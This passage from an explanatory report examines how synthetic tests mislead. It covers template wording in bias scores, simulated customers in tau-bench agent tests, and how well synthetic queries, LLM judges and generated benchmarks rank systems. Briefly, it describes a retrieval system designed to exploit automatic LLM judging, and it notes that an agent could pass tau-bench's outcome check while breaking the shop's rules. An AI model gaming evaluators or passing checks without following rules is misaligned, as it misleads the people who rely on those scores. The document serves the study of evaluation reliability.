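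On the 117 remaining questions, accuracy with added details was 0 to 2 points lower than without them, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. Better models can't fully explain this result, because GPT-4o was also in the original study. A second model that checked the details kept 36% of them rather than 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

Ambiguous questions therefore probably caused much of the original drop. But the filter may also have kept the details that were easiest to ignore, and not all of Apple's questions were ambiguous. For example, o1-mini's answer to the kiwi question was wrong because small kiwis still count.

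### Bias scores depend on the wording

Templates are common in tests of social bias. A builder can write "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]", insert male and female names, and see whether a model rates the sentences differently. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded such templates while keeping roughly the same meaning, for example changing this one to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

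Thirteen of 40 rewordings of seven sentiment templates changed the conclusion about gender bias. In nine of these, a significant difference in favour of men disappeared, and in one it reversed. The effect of rewording was larger when the model had to fill in a blank. The model associated 21.7% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women when the template was "[person] is [trait]", 66.5% when "was" replaced "is", and 6.1% when "can be described as" replaced it.

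Across four tasks, the changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% decrease to a 162% increase. These percentages can make small changes look large, since the 81% decrease was from 0.037 to 0.007. Still, one of the original tests produced its roughly 2 million items by putting different word combinations into a single template, so it sampled only one wording.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found that small edits could also change which model looked less biased. They used Winogender, which measures how often a model changes its answer about whom a pronoun refers to when "he" becomes "she". In one sentence, for example, an engineer tells a client that "he" must make future payments on time. Winogender's creators intended it to reveal bias, not to prove its absence. SpanBERT looked less biased than a small UnifiedQA model on the original sentences, but more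 biased when the team added an adjective before the occupation. A model may pick the nearest person for reasons unrelated to gender, which can affect its bias score.

Wording still affects newer models' scores, though their rankings can be fairly stable. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models with five equivalent wordings, and each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 points. Four of the wordings ranked the models almost as the combined results did (Kendall's τ of at least 0.929), while the fifth agreed less (τ = 0.714). These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because each wording also contributed to the combined ranking. Some of the variation was random, since repeating the same prompt three times changed 6.3% of outcomes, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings.

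Rewording can also affect whether a model answers at all. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate the intelligence of people in places identified by coordinates. The model refused 10% of the time with the original template and 61% when the rating scale was reversed. A bias score based only on the answers it gave would cover a much smaller share of the places with the reversed scale.

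### Finding a needle in a long text

A test built from a template can measure a skill reliably but give little information about performance on real tasks. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a program hides a short piece of information in a long text, and the model has to find it. The builder controls the length of the text and the position of the "needle", and the answer is easy to check. Summarising a novel also involves reading a long text, but the model has to connect information from many places in it.

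*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on synthetic recall and six kinds of application, including summarisation and answering questions from retrieved passages. Needle test scores did not reliably predict performance on the applications. One reason is that most models had perfect needle scores, so the test couldn't show which of them was better. On RULER, a harder synthetic test that extends the needle test, Gemini 1.5 Flash surprisingly beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

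Scores on some synthetic tasks correlated well with scores on the applications, and Yen and colleagues kept those tasks in their benchmark. In one, the model has to find the right needle among several similar ones in the text. For quick checks during development, they recommend testing models on answering questions from retrieved passages, which predicted scores on the other applications better than the synthetic tasks did. But their applications are also tests, built from existing datasets.

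## Simulated users in tests of AI agents

A fixed list of questions can't test an agent that handles refunds, because what a customer says next depends on the agent's last message. τ-bench therefore uses a simulated customer that follows written instructions the agent never sees. The agent has a shop's rules and a set of tools for looking up and changing orders. The two exchange messages until the simulated customer sends a stop signal, and a program then checks the shop's final database and the agent's messages against the answer key.

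This check needs no human grader, but it covers only the outcome. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass even if it broke the shop's rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

The simulated customer is part of the test item, along with the instruction and the starting database, because all three affect how hard the task is. Using a newer model to play the customer therefore creates a new test, even if the instructions stay the same.

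Yao and colleagues use the variation in the customer's wording between runs to measure reliability. Their metric pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

τ-bench reports pass^k, the estimated probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts scores 0.75 for *k* = 1 and 15/28, or about 0.54, for *k* = 2. On the benchmark's retail tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from about 61% for *k* = 1 to about 25% for *k* = 8. But an attempt can also fail because the simulated customer left out half of its request, so pass^k measures the consistency of the agent and the simulated customer together.

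### People and simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University paid 451 people in the United States to play customers, following τ-bench's instructions. Three separate groups each covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, producing 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

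The models were wordier and more polite than the participants. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of the participants' messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Polite expressions appeared in 15.3% of the participants' messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, where the customer wants to return an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences, and later confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in a single message. It finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

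GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people (14.6% vs. 7.3% of messages) and was more likely to switch to a different request (19.1% vs. 8.4%). People used more accusing language than any of the simulators. The team interprets the differences in switching and accusing language as reactions to the agent's mistakes, but it counted both over all messages without checking whether a mistake had just occurred.

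To summarise such differences, the team created the User-Sim Index, or USI. For each behaviour, it compares the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = 100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Averaging the similarities within four groups of behaviours gives $D_1$ (communication style), $D_2$ (how much information the customer gives, and when), $D_3$ (clarification) and $D_4$ (reactions to errors). The index is

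$$\text{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100\,(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}}{6}.$$

Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match the participants' ratings in a survey. ECE, the expected calibration error, compares the agent's success rates. The team sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, and

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|,$$

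where $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are at level $b$, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0. The participants scored 92.7 when the team compared the three groups with one another.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information given | 86.6 | 97.9 |
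| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **USI** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Style and survey ratings account for about two-thirds of the difference, while the agent's success accounts for very little. A simulator can therefore have a low index and still give a realistic success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index was 60.3, but its ECE of 0.081 matched the ECE between groups of people. For a builder who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds, the ECE is more useful than the index. Newer models did not reliably score higher on the index. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

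The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, at rates of up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer the information the agent needs and stay cooperative when it makes mistakes.

The agent succeeded less often with each of the four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes earlier work in which user models trained on real conversations also lowered assistants' scores, and concludes that they exposed weaknesses that overly cooperative simulators hide. But a simulator that lowers the score isn't necessarily more realistic. Zhou and colleagues think that their four specialised models were simply bad at following complicated instructions.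 One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

Asking a model to behave more like a person didn't work well. On 50 of the tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional language became rarer. The ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29.

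### Task difficulty and dialect

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and first changed only the model playing the customer. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points, so the differences among the first three could be due to chance. The gap of almost 9 points between the lowest and highest rates is larger than many differences between competing agents.

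The team then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It chose 18 tasks based on five runs of the benchmark with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. The agent had completed three of the tasks in none of the runs, three in one run, and so on up to three in all five. This selection made the average success rate with simulated customers 50%. With US participants it was 45.2%.

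The two rates differed more at particular levels of difficulty. On tasks the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with the participants. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make agents look worse than they are on the hardest tasks and better on moderately hard ones.

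The first half of this conclusion is doubtful because the same five runs defined the difficulty levels and supplied the simulated success rates. A task with a true success rate of 30% fails five times in a row about one time in six, so some of the "0%" tasks probably failed every run by chance. Running the simulator again on the same tasks would show how many. Chance can't easily explain the second half, because the average success rate over all 115 tasks was about 68%, so tasks picked for scoring 60% should, if anything, do slightly better on a second try. But that result comes from only three tasks.

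The success rate also depended on who played the customer. Among US participants, it was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The effect of dialect can't be separated from other differences between the two groups of speakers. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant.

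A single simulator can't represent both groups. Its 50% average is almost exactly right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. However, 11 of the 18 tasks also changed difficulty level in the new runs, so some of these changes may be noise.

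### Faults that don't affect the score

A simulated customer can also fail to follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked for this in 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks from the τ-bench family, keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent while seven different models played the customer. The agent's average score ranged from .644 with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer to .796 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the retail tasks, it ranged from .588 to .886. Each simulator attempted each task only once, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

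For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for the customer based on the instruction, and later judged whether the simulator had met them. A conversation counted as faithful only if the simulator met every criterion. Of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, 24.4% were not faithful.

The most common fault, with 480 cases, was giving information too early. Under their guidelines, simulators should wait until the agent asks for a detail, but one gave its name and phone number at the start of a telecom conversation. This fault lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average, and the direction of the effect varied between simulators and domains. Departing from the customer's goal was less common, with 134 cases, but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points on average.

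The score doesn't reflect early disclosure because the final database is the same whether the customer gave her number at once or after three questions. But in successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average when the customer said too much. If the test is meant to show that an agent can find out what it needs, some successes aren't evidence of that ability.

Jain and Sandhu measure whether simulators follow instructions, not whether they are realistic. A real customer may well open with her name and phone number. Their judge also misses some faults. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulated customer failed to make a required change on its device, such as turning off airplane mode, but the judge still rated 23 of these as meeting every criterion.

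Measures of realism can miss faults in simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator, such as approving broken work, favouring one agent or pursuing the wrong goal, and checked whether existing measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the faults, and three other sets of measures detected five or six each. The index compares averages over many conversations, so it can miss a simulated customer who asks for the wrong thing in a natural way.

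The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but they designed it after finding these gaps, and they counted a fault as detected if any one measure in a set detected it. Even in their set, the measures that compare whole populations missed one fault, in which the simulator ended conversations early. The unaltered simulator wrote more messages than real users did, so this fault made it look more realistic.

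### Paid participants are not customers

The human results in the two τ-bench studies come from people paid to follow a script. If a participant forgets to request one of the scripted changes, such as exchanging an office chair, the final database is wrong and the agent fails, even if it did everything she asked. Real customers have no script, so they can't cause this kind of failure.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with participants and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Agents' lower success rate with people may therefore partly reflect participants' mistakes with the script rather than realistic behaviour that agents find difficult. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only conversations in which a model judged that the participant had played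 the role well. The 40.0% figure also means that simulated users may be at fault for many of an agent's failures on the benchmark.

In the Carnegie Mellon study, the participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. They may have been too generous, or the agent may have solved the problem in a way that the answer key didn't cover.

Participants also have no stake in the result, so someone paid to return an air purifier won't decide that it isn't worth the trouble. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) compared simulators with real customers in 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen stopped a sample of the conversations at several points and had a simulator write the parent's next message. A model then rated the real and simulated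 messages by how close the parent seemed to buying, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding).

Parents who never paid were resisting in 25.1% of their real messages but 13.5% of the simulated ones, and considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. On average, the simulator placed non-buyers 0.40 steps too close to buying, but buyers only 0.09 steps too close. Chen then added an instruction that the simulated parent could be uninterested or impatient. This reduced the error for non-buyers to 0.10 steps but placed buyers 0.19 steps too far from buying, so the difference between the groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator can't identify which parents should lose interest.

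But even a perfect simulator would show a difference of this kind, because it has only the conversation so far, while a real parent's next message also reflects private intentions that affect whether she pays. Suppose that at some point half of the parents are about to refuse and half are about to ask the price. A perfect simulator would produce the same mixture of replies for everyone, so its replies would look too keen for the parents who later don't buy and too reluctant for those who do. Better evidence of a fault is that the simulator's replies were too keen on average before the extra instruction. This evidence comes from one service in one country, and people have not checked the model's classifications.

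Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also judged simulated users against real ones, using 351 sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps and designs. In one session, a user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. When the researchers replayed it with a simulated user, one agent delivered the image files and another supplied only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another replay, the simulated user found a programming mistake and told the agent how to fix it, whereas the real user had only complained that the program wasn't updating.

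### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are cheap and can repeat a task any number of times. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes testing with live users as prohibitively expensive. In *UserProxyBench*, running Gemma-31B as the customer cost about $0.0175 per conversation, so all 375 tasks cost less than $7, excluding the cost of running the agent. A developer can afford to repeat such a test after every change to an agent. *T1-Bench* also cites reproducibility as an advantage, because the data and tools stay the same between runs, although the wording of the conversation may change.

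Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators valuable for rapid development. If a change to an agent raises its success rate from 50% to 75% with the same simulator, the change has probably made the agent better at the tested tasks. A five-point difference between agents tested with different simulators is weak evidence that one agent is better, since the choice of simulator alone can change the score by 9 to 15 points.

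A comparison between agents can be unfair even when they are tested with the same simulator. Suppose one agent asks for a missing order number and another guesses it. If the simulated customer always gives the number in its first message, both agents succeed and the test doesn't show the difference between them. A simulator's ability to rank agents correctly, measured by rank agreement, is therefore separate from its ability to sound human.

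Test builders can reduce these problems by reporting which model played the customer, repeating the test with a second model, and reading a sample of failures to see whether the agent or the simulated customer caused them. They can also use a program to check when the customer revealed each detail, and score early disclosures separately. They need conversations with real customers to measure how much the success rate differs from the one in real use.

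## Whether synthetic tests rank systems in the right order

A synthetic test that gives scores that are too high can still be useful if it ranks systems in the right order. Someone choosing between two assistants may need only the ranking. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats keeping models in the same order as real data does as the minimum requirement for a synthetic benchmark, even if it fails to reproduce their accuracy on real data.

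Synthetic tests rank systems in the right order only if the synthetic gap Δ is similar across the systems. The closer two systems are in performance, the more similar their gaps have to be.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the systems' true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{use}}$, and their gaps are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_\Delta$ and unrelated to the true scores. The expected share of pairs that the synthetic test reverses is then

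$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sigma_{\text{use}}}\right).$$

If the gaps between systems' synthetic and true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the synthetic test puts 9% of pairs in the wrong order when the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 31% when the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The items are equally distorted in both cases, but the test reverses more pairs in the second because the systems' true scores are closer together.

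Kendall's τ gives the share of wrongly ordered pairs as (1 − τ)/2 (*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, 2026). The two cases above therefore correspond to τ values of about 0.81 and 0.37.

### Search engines tested on generated queries

Some of the most direct evidence comes from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Every participating system gets the same queries, and expert assessors grade the passages it returns on a scale from irrelevant to perfectly relevant. In 2023, TREC's Deep Learning track included both real and synthetic queries, so researchers could rank the same systems on each type.

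For *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues drew 1,000 random passages, dropped those that GPT-4 rated as poor, and had GPT-4 and a small model called T5 write queries that the remaining passages would answer. Experts considered 97 of these queries and kept 31, removing those that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. The results therefore apply to carefully selected queries, and unfiltered ones might rank systems less accurately.

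The team compared 31 systems, which form 465 pairs. Their main score, NDCG@10, is higher when a system puts the most relevant passages at the top of its first ten results. They based the reference ranking on the 51 real queries and human judgements.

| Judgements on the synthetic queries | τ with the reference ranking | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 0.8151 | 43 (9.2%) |
| GPT-4 | 0.8568 | about 33 (7.2%) |
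| Only the source passage counts as relevant | 0.157 | 196 (42.2%) |

The last row shows how much the answer key matters. A builder can skip all judging by treating the passage that a query came from as its only right answer, but then a system gets no credit for returning a different passage, even if it answers the query equally well.

GPT-4's judgements preserved the order even though they often differed from the assessors'. On synthetic queries, GPT-4 gave the top grade to only 28% of the passages that assessors had rated perfectly relevant. Such errors have little effect on a ranking if they affect all systems about equally. The ranking was slightly closer to the reference with GPT-4's judgements than with human ones, but the difference is only about ten pairs of systems and the paper gives no margin of error, so it is not good evidence that GPT-4 judges better than people.

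### Longer queries and higher scores

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied the same 51 real and 31 synthetic queries more closely and found that the synthetic queries were longer. But according to the lengths reported in the 2024 paper, only GPT-4's queries were longer. They averaged 10.7 words, compared with 5.7 for T5's queries and 5.8 for the real ones.

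The wording differed too. "What" made up 7.1% of the words in real queries and 3.8% in synthetic ones, and "how" made up 4.4% and 1.1%. "The" was more common in synthetic queries, at 5.6% compared with 2.4%. The team suggests that real users prefer direct questions about facts. There were so few queries, though, that "what" appeared only 21 times in the real set and 10 times in the synthetic one.

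Systems of all types tended to score higher on the synthetic queries. To separate the possible causes, the team fitted a linear mixed-effects model to 5,740 scores, which estimates how much each factor adds to a score while allowing each system its own baseline. The team ran the model for NDCG and for MAP, which both measure how well a system ranks relevant passages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Effect on NDCG | Effect on MAP |
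|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judged the passages | +0.207 | +0.069 |
| GPT-4 wrote the query | +0.059 | +0.030 |
| Extra effect when GPT-4 did both | −0.040 | +0.026 |
| Extra effect when GPT-4 judged a GPT-based system | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.032 |

Compared with other queries of the same length and difficulty, a query from GPT-4 raised NDCG by about 6 points with human judgements but only about 2 points with GPT-4's judgements.

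The figure of 0.207 is harder to interpret. In the model, the effect of GPT-4's judging varies with the length and difficulty of the query, so 0.207 is the effect when these variables are zero, which may not be the average effect. The margins of error are probably also too small, because the model has a baseline for each system but not for each query. All the systems answered the same 18 queries from GPT-4, so those scores are not independent, just as scores on variants of one template are not.

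A rise that is the same for every system doesn't change their order, so the last row of the table matters most for rankings. It suggests that GPT-4's judgements slightly favour GPT-based systems, at least on MAP. The model has no matching term for GPT-4's queries, so it can't show whether they also favour GPT-based systems. After plotting much the same data, the 2024 paper found little or no bias, while the 2025 paper reports that GPT-based systems gained from both GPT-4's queries and its judgements.

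Even so, the 2025 paper concludes that the bias matters less for comparing systems than for measuring their absolute performance. *STCALIR* (Hatem, Mammasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that τ in that study ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, so between 4.5% and 14% of pairs of systems were reversed.

### Disagreement among the best systems

A high Kendall's τ can come mostly from weak systems, which almost any test will rank at the bottom. The best evidence for this comes from studies that keep human-written queries but replace the human assessors with a model. These studies test synthetic judgements, so they apply only indirectly to synthetic queries.

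*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reanalysed 75 systems from TREC 2024. Across all 75, Kendall's τ between the rankings from human and model judgements was 0.89, so about 5% of system pairs were reversed. Among the 20 best systems, τ was 0.51, with 24% of pairs reversed. The system ranked first using the model's judgements ranked fifth using human ones.

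Another system fell from 5th place to 28th. Its makers had designed it to exploit automatic judging by pooling results from 15 searches and having GPT-4o pick the best passages. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system using the judging model to reorder its own results. The reordering improved the systems by human standards too, but it made the model's judgements much less useful for telling them apart. Among the top five systems, τ fell to −0.40.

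Someone who wants to show that a new search method beats the best existing ones needs the order at the top to be right. But τ can be lower among the best 20 systems even when the model's judgements are good. The formula above predicts a drop whenever the systems are closer together, and the human ranking was also uncertain because assessors had judged only 27 queries. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) cites a τ of about 0.90 between two independent sets of human judgements, which is close to the 0.89 for all 75 systems. Comparing two sets of human judgements on the top 20 alone would show how much of the drop comes from the model.

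More queries may help synthetic tests rank systems correctly. *SynDL* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to judge 637,063 pairs of queries and passages. The 1,988 queries, 500 of them synthetic, came from five years of the Deep Learning track. The resulting ranking of the 2019 systems agreed with the human one at τ = 0.857, and the five best systems of 2023 had the same ranks as in the human ranking.

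Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion with the same data, using a version of τ that gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. With NDCG, ordinary τ was between 0.80 and 0.90 over the five years, and the weighted version was between 0.77 and 0.85. With average precision, which underlies MAP, the weighted version fell as low as 0.49. Some systems moved by more than 40 places.

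Otero and colleagues also looked at pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human judgements. Under GPT-4's judgements, 36% to 67% of these pairs differed significantly on NDCG, even with equal numbers of queries. Otero and colleagues call these differences false positives, but some may be real, because human assessors had judged only 43 to 82 queries a year. The human and synthetic judgements also covered different queries, so some systems would have changed rank even if people had judged everything.

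### Varying the retrieval or the language model

Agreement also depends on how the compared systems differ. van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied systems that search a document collection and then have a language model write an answer from the retrieved passages. They ranked the systems on questions from people, and again on questions that GPT-4o wrote from the same document collections. They used four datasets:

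| Dataset | Questions from people | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Written by crowd workers about Wikipedia pages, with very short answers | 100 |
| ASQA | Ambiguous questions with long answers based on Wikipedia | 100 |
| Launchpad | Asked by users of a software product's help assistant | 94 |
| Sales | Asked by users of an assistant for sales documents | 99 |

GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each dataset, with reference answers, and the team deliberately did no filtering.

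In the first experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers and only the retrieval settings changed. Three of the systems gave the model up to one, five, or ten passages, and the fourth always gave it the top ten, however poorly they matched the question. The synthetic and human rankings mostly agreed. Averaged over the datasets, τ was 0.84 when the team scored answers with BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with the reference answer. It was 0.67 both for ROUGE, a similar measure, and for a measure of similarity in meaning.

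Agreement was poor on one measure, context precision, which scores whether the search puts useful passages first (average τ = 0.08). The top passage was usually enough for GPT-4o's questions, so all four settings scored well on them, but the single-passage setting did clearly worse on most of the human question sets. A developer relying on this measure and the synthetic questions might conclude that one passage is enough.

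The second experiment kept retrieval fixed and varied the language model, comparing GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and, except on the Sales dataset, a small Llama model. The rankings now differed substantially. Several combinations of dataset and measure gave a τ that was near zero or negative, so in some cases the synthetic test put more pairs of models in the wrong order than in the right one.

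The condition on Δ can explain the contrast. The systems in the first experiment all wrote in GPT-4o mini's style, so easier questions probably raised their scores by similar amounts. The models in the second experiment wrote in different styles, and some styles may suit GPT-4o's specific questions better than people's vaguer ones. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions it wrote itself. The reference answers can't fully explain the disagreement, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use them.

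Neither result is precise. Four systems form only six pairs, so each reversal lowers τ by a third, and a random order would reach 0.67 or better one time in six. An average that high across four datasets is much less likely by chance, but the systems were easy to rank because scores on both kinds of question usually rose with the number of passages. Van Elburg and his co-authors did not test for significance because there were so few systems.

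The human side of the comparison may also be skewed, because experts produced the reference answers for Launchpad and Sales by editing those of an existing AI assistant. This may favour language models that write like that assistant, so some of the disagreement in the second experiment may come from the reference answers rather than the synthetic questions.

### Near-perfect agreement in the makers' own tests

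The highest rank correlations come from people who build benchmark generators. *YourBench* reports a Spearman's ρ of 1, a perfect match, between model rankings on its generated questions and on the original MMLU. The result covers eight Qwen and Llama models from 2023 and 2024, with each model's score averaged over seven subjects. The models range from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, so most pairs are easy to order.

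The perfect score also depended on some luck. On the generated questions, the average of the paper's subject scores is about 0.2 points higher for Qwen1 72B than for Qwen2.5 7B, and each average has a standard error of roughly 1 point. A slightly different set of questions could have reversed the two models' order.

When scores were split by subject, ρ was only 0.30 across all 56 combinations of model and subject. This figure pools subjects whose difficulty changed in opposite directions, so it can understate how well the order of models held within a subject. Qwen2.5 72B scored 39 points lower on the generated social science questions than on the originals, but 9 points higher on virology. In world religions, the generated questions reversed only 2 of the 28 pairs of models. A user can therefore use the generated scores to compare models within a subject, but not to judge whether a model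 knows more virology than social science.

Tests generated by BenchMaker, the method from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as human-made tests of mathematics, language understanding and common sense, with an average ρ of 0.966. If every disagreement was a swap between models in adjacent ranks, about 5 of the 66 pairs were reversed, which would give a τ of about 0.85. The generation method does seem to matter, since the linear correlation with the human-made mathematics test was 0.935 for BenchMaker but 0.687 for questions from a plain prompt.

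*SILENCER*, the later paper on generator self-bias by several of the same researchers, found a weaker linear correlation between BenchMaker's tests and human-made ones. It was between 0.65 and 0.79 in the same three subjects, compared with at least 0.935 for each in the BenchMaker paper. The two papers used different sets of generators, and the models tested in *SILENCER* may have been closer in ability, so the high figures may not hold for other models.

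The BenchMaker paper argues that faulty questions don't affect the statistical significance of a ranking. Its proof assumes that two models score equally well on the faulty questions, which isn't true when one of them shares the generator's mistakes.

Majurski and Matuszek tested 13 models and found more varied agreement. They compared results on a mix of questions from five generators with results on human-written questions, averaged over 12 datasets. The correlation (ρ) was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions but 0.61 for open-ended ones. With a single generator, the multiple-choice correlation ranged from 0.25 for questions written by a small Llama model to 0.92 for those written by Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 mini's questions were so easy that every model scored near 100%, and ρ was 0.75. Majurski and Matuszek also used textbooks to recreate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of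 MMLU, and got a ρ of 0.83. They say the method is not yet suitable for the most capable models.

All three projects measured agreement with human-written tests, not with real use. Their results also don't hold for every task. On the reading test CondaQA, for example, the ranking of five models changed when GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions.

### How well two real tests agree

Two samples of real items won't give exactly the same ranking either. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of real data tables, estimates that rankings from two versions with 54 datasets each would agree at a τ of about 0.86, so about 7% of pairs would be reversed even without synthetic items. Some of the 43 reversed pairs in the 2023 search results may therefore be due to sampling rather than synthetic queries. Two sets of 51 and 31 real queries would also disagree on some pairs, but the 2024 paper doesn't report how many.

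*BenchBrowser* describes a way to estimate how closely rankings agree when only the sample of items differs. An evaluator repeatedly draws two random subsets of the same size from the real items, ranks the systems on each, and averages τ between the two rankings. If real subsets agree at 0.85 and a synthetic set of that size agrees with a real subset at 0.82, the synthetic items rank the systems almost as well as real ones. If the synthetic set agrees at only 0.5, the gap between real and synthetic scores probably differs between systems.

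The library benchmark *SHELF* ranked 24 embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that a computer can search and sort them. The ranking on synthetic documents had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on passages from Project Gutenberg's books, and 0.77 with the ranking on library catalogue records. The two real rankings had a correlation of 0.958 with each other, although one collection contains running prose and the other short records. The synthetic ranking was useful, but it differed more from each real ranking than the real rankings did from each other.

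A simple classifier scored much higher on the synthetic documents (0.88) than on the book passages (0.51) or the catalogue records (0.56). One reason is that the synthetic documents named their own subject about three times as often as the book passages did. Removing the words that named the subject, along with related words, lowered scores but hardly changed the order of the models.

*SHELF* also shows the danger of testing too few systems. The correlation between model rankings on two of its synthetic tasks was only 0.45 for the first nine models to finish, but 0.815 for all 24. The first nine were all small, so they may have been too close in ability for either task to order them reliably.

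## What expert plausibility review can and cannot establish

A benchmark builder needs scores on real items to measure a synthetic gap or check a ranking, but may have none. Many builders instead ask experts whether the synthetic items could occur in reality and whether the answer keys are right. This plausibility review catches many faults. But experts usually judge one item at a time, and their judgments don't show how common such cases are or how well systems will handle them.

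### How a review works

*MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems that interpret and edit medical images. The team generated 9,000 tasks, each with an image, an instruction and a reference answer, then drew a random sample of 1,000 for review, covering every kind of task and image. Random sampling matters because a builder who chooses which items to review may choose the best ones.

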